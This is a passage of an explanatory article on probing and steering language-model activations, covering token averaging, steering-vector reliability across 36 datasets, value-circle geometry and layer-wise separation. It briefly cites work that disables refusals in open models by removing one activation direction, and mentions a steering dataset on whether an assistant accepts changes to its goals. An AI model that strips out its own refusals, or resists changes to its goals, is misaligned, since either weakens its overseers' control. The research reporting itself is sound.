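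For the *direction* from gripper to object, by contrast, one probe was enough at all distances. Separate probes were up to 3 degrees worse in the near range and at most 1.1 degrees better in the far range. Yet the cosine between the near and far direction probes was also low, at 0.08, compared with 0.13 for two estimates of the same probe. A low cosine between probes from two contexts is therefore weak evidence of separate codes unless separate probes also predict better.

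### When averaging is right

None of this makes averaging a mistake. It is the natural way to estimate a concept's centre, and hence a difference of means, because topic and wording cancel if they vary independently of the concept. With m texts of n tokens each, the noise in the overall average has variance

ρ/m + (1 − ρ)/(mn).

The first term comes from what the tokens of a text have in common, and only more texts can reduce it. With ρ = 0.2, the error for a thousand tokens is 0.14 if they come from ten texts and 0.03 if they come from a thousand. Many short texts are therefore much better than a few long ones for estimating a direction. But adding texts does not remove the bias that arises when a topic is more common on one side of the comparison, as with the mixed film and restaurant reviews.

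Averaging also suits concepts that affect a whole text slightly, such as a formal tone, and it protects against stray tokens. In Goldberg and colleagues' comparison, the average beat two common alternatives, the last token and a random token, on all six datasets. A researcher who can't use the highest token is therefore usually better off averaging than picking one position.

### Checking before averaging

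The robot study's controls, combined with the token example, suggest a procedure for deciding whether an average is safe to use.

1. *Look at the tokens.* Plot the readings of individual tokens for texts with and without the concept. A long upper tail suggests a concentrated signal, and a small shift of the whole distribution suggests a spread-out one.
2. *Estimate the correlation within texts.* If single tokens have variance 1 and the averages of ordinary 100-token texts have variance 0.208 instead of 0.01, ρ is 0.2. Report this together with the text length, since the separation of the averages depends on both.
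3. *Compare summaries on new texts.* Test the average, the highest token and something in between, such as the average of the top 10% of tokens. Choose thresholds on separate data, and make sure that texts with and without the concept have similar lengths, because longer texts have higher maxima by chance.
4. *Split the contexts.* Estimate the direction separately for each dataset, topic or range of values. Compare the cosine between these estimates with the cosine between two estimates from the same context, using separate texts for each. Run the procedure on artificial data with one known direction as well, to see what cosine it gives when there is nothing to find.
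5. *Test whether the split helps.* Train one probe on everything, let it adjust its scale and offset in each context, and compare it with separate probes on held-out data from that context. Score every context against its own variance, so that a wide range can't hide errors in a narrow one.

In MolmoBot, distance and direction both have a low cosine between near and far, but only direction passes the last test. If a concept passes, a single averaged direction loses little for the contexts tested. Results can still differ on a new kind of text, as they did for neuron 221, so the check should include at least one dataset that wasn't used to find the direction.

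## Whether measured separation predicts the effect of interventions

A probe shows only that a distinction can be read from the activations. To test whether the model uses that distinction, researchers change the activations and check the output. They have also used such tests to check whether geometry predicts which concepts are easy to steer, which steering methods work, and which layer is best for intervening.

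### Separation without use

In the toy film reviews, the first and third coordinates each separate the two groups, with a Fisher's criterion of 18 for the first and 32 for the third. Suppose the later layers output "good" or "bad" depending only on whether the first coordinate is above 2.5. Changing the third coordinate then has no effect on the output, even though that coordinate separates the reviews better than the first.

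Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the output by about g · v, where g is the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. Separation is measured from where the activations lie, without using the later layers on which the gradient depends. Training connects separation and the gradient to some extent, because it seldom rewards a model for computing a distinction that no later layer uses. But the model may use a distinction only at other tokens or for other tasks, or may produce it as a by-product of another computation.

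### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention adds a concept vector s, usually a difference of means, with a chosen strength λ:

x′ = x + λs.

If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to something in the vector. That could be a concept other than the intended one, as with the toy politeness direction that overlaps with sentiment. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction also changes the output, so random vectors of the same length are a useful control.

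Removing a direction u of length one sets its reading to zero:

x′ = x − (u · x)u.

If removing a direction by setting its reading to zero weakens the relevant behaviour, the model probably relies on that direction. But zero isn't always neutral. The toy reviews have sentiment readings from 0.6 to 7.2, so a reading of 0 is more negative than any of them, and the midpoint between the group means, 3.9, would be a more neutral choice. If the removal has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information in another direction or compute it again later.

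A third option is to replace the reading with one from another input, as Engels and colleagues did with positions on the weekday circle. This keeps the reading within its normal range.

### Steering 36 behaviours

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) compares the geometry of activations with steering success on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset has 1,000 questions about one behaviour or attitude, such as whether an AI assistant would accept changes to its goals. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour or attitude and one that doesn't.

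The researchers appended each answer to its question and recorded the activation of Llama 2 7B Chat at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector was the average difference between matching and non-matching answers over 250 questions. They added it while the model answered 500 new questions and measured the change in

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the model's score for a token before it converts scores to probabilities.

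The vectors raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Some of these failures are expected because of the A/B answer format. If everything after layer 13 were linear, a vector would shift the balance between "A" and "B" by the same amount on every question. A shift toward "A" would then raise m when A is the matching answer and lower it by the same amount when B is. Reliable steering therefore requires later layers to combine the added concept with the order of the options.

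Braun and colleagues tested two properties of the training activations as predictors. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. The *discriminability index*, d′, is the gap between the group means divided by the typical standard deviation, both measured along the steering direction. It equals the square root of Fisher's criterion along that direction.

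Agreement and d′ can differ a lot. If every pair of answers differs by (2, 0), but the questions scatter along the first axis with a standard deviation of 4, agreement is 1 and d′ is only 0.5. If examples from the earlier two groups in 1,000 dimensions are paired at random, d′ is 4 but agreement is about 0.09, because scatter in every direction lowers agreement.

Across the 36 datasets, the two measures were correlated with each other, and both predicted larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences mostly pointed along the steering vector. In the six least steerable, they pointed in many directions, some orthogonal to it. Braun and colleagues plot these relationships but give no correlation coefficients in the text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on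 the same question, reports that both predictors are statistically significant. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for statistical significance, and it would explain only 11% of the variation.

### Alternative explanations for the correlation

Part of the correlation between d′ and the size of the effect may come from the length of the vectors. Most of the experiments added each vector at its original length, with λ = 1. A longer difference of means raises d′, other things being equal, and also changes the model's activations more when added. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would remove this link. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because when effects are small, lengthening a vector changes their size but not their sign.

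The answer tokens could also produce a correlation. If the matching answer in some dataset were nearly always "Yes", the two groups would separate well because "Yes" and "No" are different tokens, and a vector that favoured "Yes" would appear to steer towards the behaviour. Balancing the answers prevents this, and reporting results separately for each answer would show whether any of the effect remains.

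Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that spurious biases contribute substantially to steering effects for some concepts. They also compared several models and found that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This fits the idea that clear, consistent examples produce both good separation and good steering vectors.

Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. A low d′ along the steering direction doesn't establish that no such direction exists. The thesis illustrates a case in which two groups overlap considerably along the line between their means, yet a different linear cut separates them fairly well.

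The thesis also measures separation along directions from linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. It fits these directions and measures separation on the same training activations. Given Cover's result on arbitrary labels, this check would be more convincing on held-out data.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five solved examples. No kind was clearly best, and the vectors had similar effects on any given dataset. Yet the cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from only 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because vectors built with the same kind of prompt from different samples of 200 to 500 questions had cosines above 0.99.

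One possible explanation is that much of each vector has no effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of three coordinates. The vectors (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) then steer equally well even though their cosine is 0.07, because the coordinates that differ have no effect. Those coordinates make up 93% of each vector's squared length. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work differently.

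### Human values on a circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compares steering methods on human values, whose relations psychologists have already studied. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges them around a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The study uses a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. For example, achievement is next to power, and self-direction is across the circle from conformity.

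For each value, the researchers used 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that they call value-neutral. They applied seven steering methods and recorded the average shift in activations that each caused. They then subtracted the average shift over all 20 values from each value's shift. For all 190 pairs of values, they rank-correlated the cosine between the two shifts with the cosine of the angle between the two values on the circle.

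Four of the methods derive their intervention from differences between the two sets of activations. CAA adds the difference of means, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards that difference without changing their length, SAS works with SAE latents, and ODESteer follows the gradient of a classifier. The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) derive their vectors from a training objective for the model's output. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation with the circle, and "gain" is how many percentage points more often the model picks the answer that expresses the value.

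| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |

Methods that steer about equally well can differ greatly in how closely their vectors match the relations among concepts. OPT and SphericalSteer have almost the same steering gain on Qwen, but their match scores are 0.11 and 0.40. On Llama, ODESteer has a much better match than COLD-Steer but a slightly lower gain.

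Abootorabi and colleagues describe the gains of the two families of methods as comparable, which is roughly true on Qwen but not on Llama, where three methods gain more than twice as much as the rest. The seven methods' ranks by match and by gain have a correlation of 0.79 in both models, so better geometry tended to go with better steering. However, the differences on Qwen are small. With a tenth of the questions held out, each gain is based on about 400 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.5 points.

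The exact size of the match is also uncertain. For CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports 0.50 when comparing methods and 0.37 when comparing models. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹², are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values would give a better null baseline.

Many of the source texts express several values, so neighbouring values on the circle may have similar vectors partly because they occur in the same arguments. When the researchers preferred texts with a single label, CAA's match on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the match for unmodified activations fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

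### What a target score leaves out

Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that the methods trained on outputs find shortcuts. One possible shortcut is agreement, because in most of the data the answer that expresses the value supports a proposal, while the other answer objects to it, for example because of its cost or side effects. A vector that made the model more agreeable would raise the score for all 20 values without representing any of them. To test this, one could compare each vector's gain on its own value with its average gain on the other 19.

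The researchers steered towards each value and tested the model on all the others, then subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average improvement of each tested value. This removes general agreement and leaves the pattern between particular pairs. They then checked whether the remaining effect declined with distance around the circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, the four methods based on activations scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The other three scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

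In the prompt-type example, most of a vector had no effect. If the vectors from methods trained on outputs had contained the right relations, hidden by such inactive components, steering would still have affected neighbouring values in the expected order. It mostly didn't, so these vectors probably lack those relations.

Geometry may therefore predict side effects on other concepts better than success on the target. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a measure of side effects that also counts their size, compared with 0.78 for the gain on the target. With so few observations, the uncertainty ranges are roughly 0.56 to 0.95 and 0.43 to 0.93, so the data can't show that geometry is the better predictor. The overlapping labels could also contribute to these correlations, since a text about two values can make both the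 values' vectors and their test results similar.

### Separation through the layers

The layer with the greatest separation seems a natural place to intervene. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tests a related idea. Henry is an independent researcher, and the paper's second version (August 2026) retracts several claims made in the first (May 2026).

The study covers seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept. At every layer, Henry divided the distance between the two group means by the typical spread, then looked for peaks in the resulting curve. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers around a peak, from one low point of the curve to the next.

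The curves often have several peaks, with an average of 2.2 zones per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, separation for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12. The count depends on the threshold for a peak, which is a rise of only 0.5% of the curve's maximum. Raising the threshold to 10% in GPT-2-XL reduces the count from ten zones to seven, one per concept. When a concept had a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between the directions at the two peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, so the "concept direction" depends heavily on the layer.

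Henry predicted that removing a concept's direction midway through its zone would suppress the concept most for the least damage to unrelated text. The prediction failed in the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, where removal worked best after the zone, because it was about equally effective at all later layers and did the least damage near the end. The layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. A follow-up with 17 concepts rates the prediction as partially supported, because choosing the region helped, although choosing the peak did not.

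The second version of the paper confirms none of its seven predictions. The first version reported that concepts peak in a fairly consistent order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47, but the new analysis gives 0.05. Henry also withdrew a claim that the best layer for reading a concept depends on the model's type of attention, and deferred the one prediction that the first version called supported.

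### Circularity in removal tests

Removing the difference of means from a layer eliminates the measured separation there by construction. If δ is the difference and u = δ/‖δ‖, the new difference is δ − (u · δ)u = 0, so only the effect on later layers or on the output is informative. In the follow-up, even among the weakest zones, 98% passed a threshold for reduced separation, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak. Henry points out that this comparison is partly circular too, because it compares layers with high separation to layers selected for low separation.

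A behavioural test avoids the circularity. Henry cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who stopped 13 open-source models from refusing requests by removing a single direction, with little effect on other abilities. In Henry's own pilot, removing a concept's direction had a specific effect on next-token predictions in 27 of 28 models. But removing it at a layer where separation peaked worked no better than removing it at a matched control layer, so the peaks gave no useful guidance on where to intervene.

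This may be partly because the measure, unlike d′, also counts scatter in directions unrelated to the concept. Henry's result therefore doesn't rule out the peak of d′ as a better guide.

Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), suggests another reason: the concept's direction may still be rotating at the layer where separation peaks. Reading the concept just after the zone was more precise than reading it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. In a control matched for layer depth, the advantage shrank to 263 of 493, about what chance would give. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from using a deeper layer, whether or not the direction has settled there.

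### Isolating the cause

A correlation between separation and steering doesn't show that separation makes steering work. Better examples, longer vectors and unbalanced answer tokens could each increase both measured separation and the steering effect. Repeating the 36-dataset comparison with equal-length vectors, balanced answers and separation measured on held-out examples would rule out the known alternative explanations, but other differences between the datasets could still explain the correlation.

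A stronger experiment would independently vary how well a concept is separated and whether the model uses it. A researcher could invent a concept, such as which of two fictional companies made a product, and fine-tune four copies of one model. In two copies, the company would determine the correct answer to a question. In the other two, the answer would be unrelated to the company, but an extra training term would keep the company readable along a chosen direction. Within each pair, another term would make the activations spread narrowly around each company's mean in one copy and widely in the other, with the same distance between the means in both. Repeating this with several invented concepts would show how much the results vary.

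The researcher would then add a vector of the same length to the activations of all four copies. If the effect depends only on whether a copy uses the company to answer, the two copies that need it should respond equally, and the other two should hardly respond. If separation matters as well, then of the two copies that need the company, the one with narrow scatter should respond more reliably. Measuring the gradient in both would show whether they differ because the later layers have learned to respond more strongly to the same shift.
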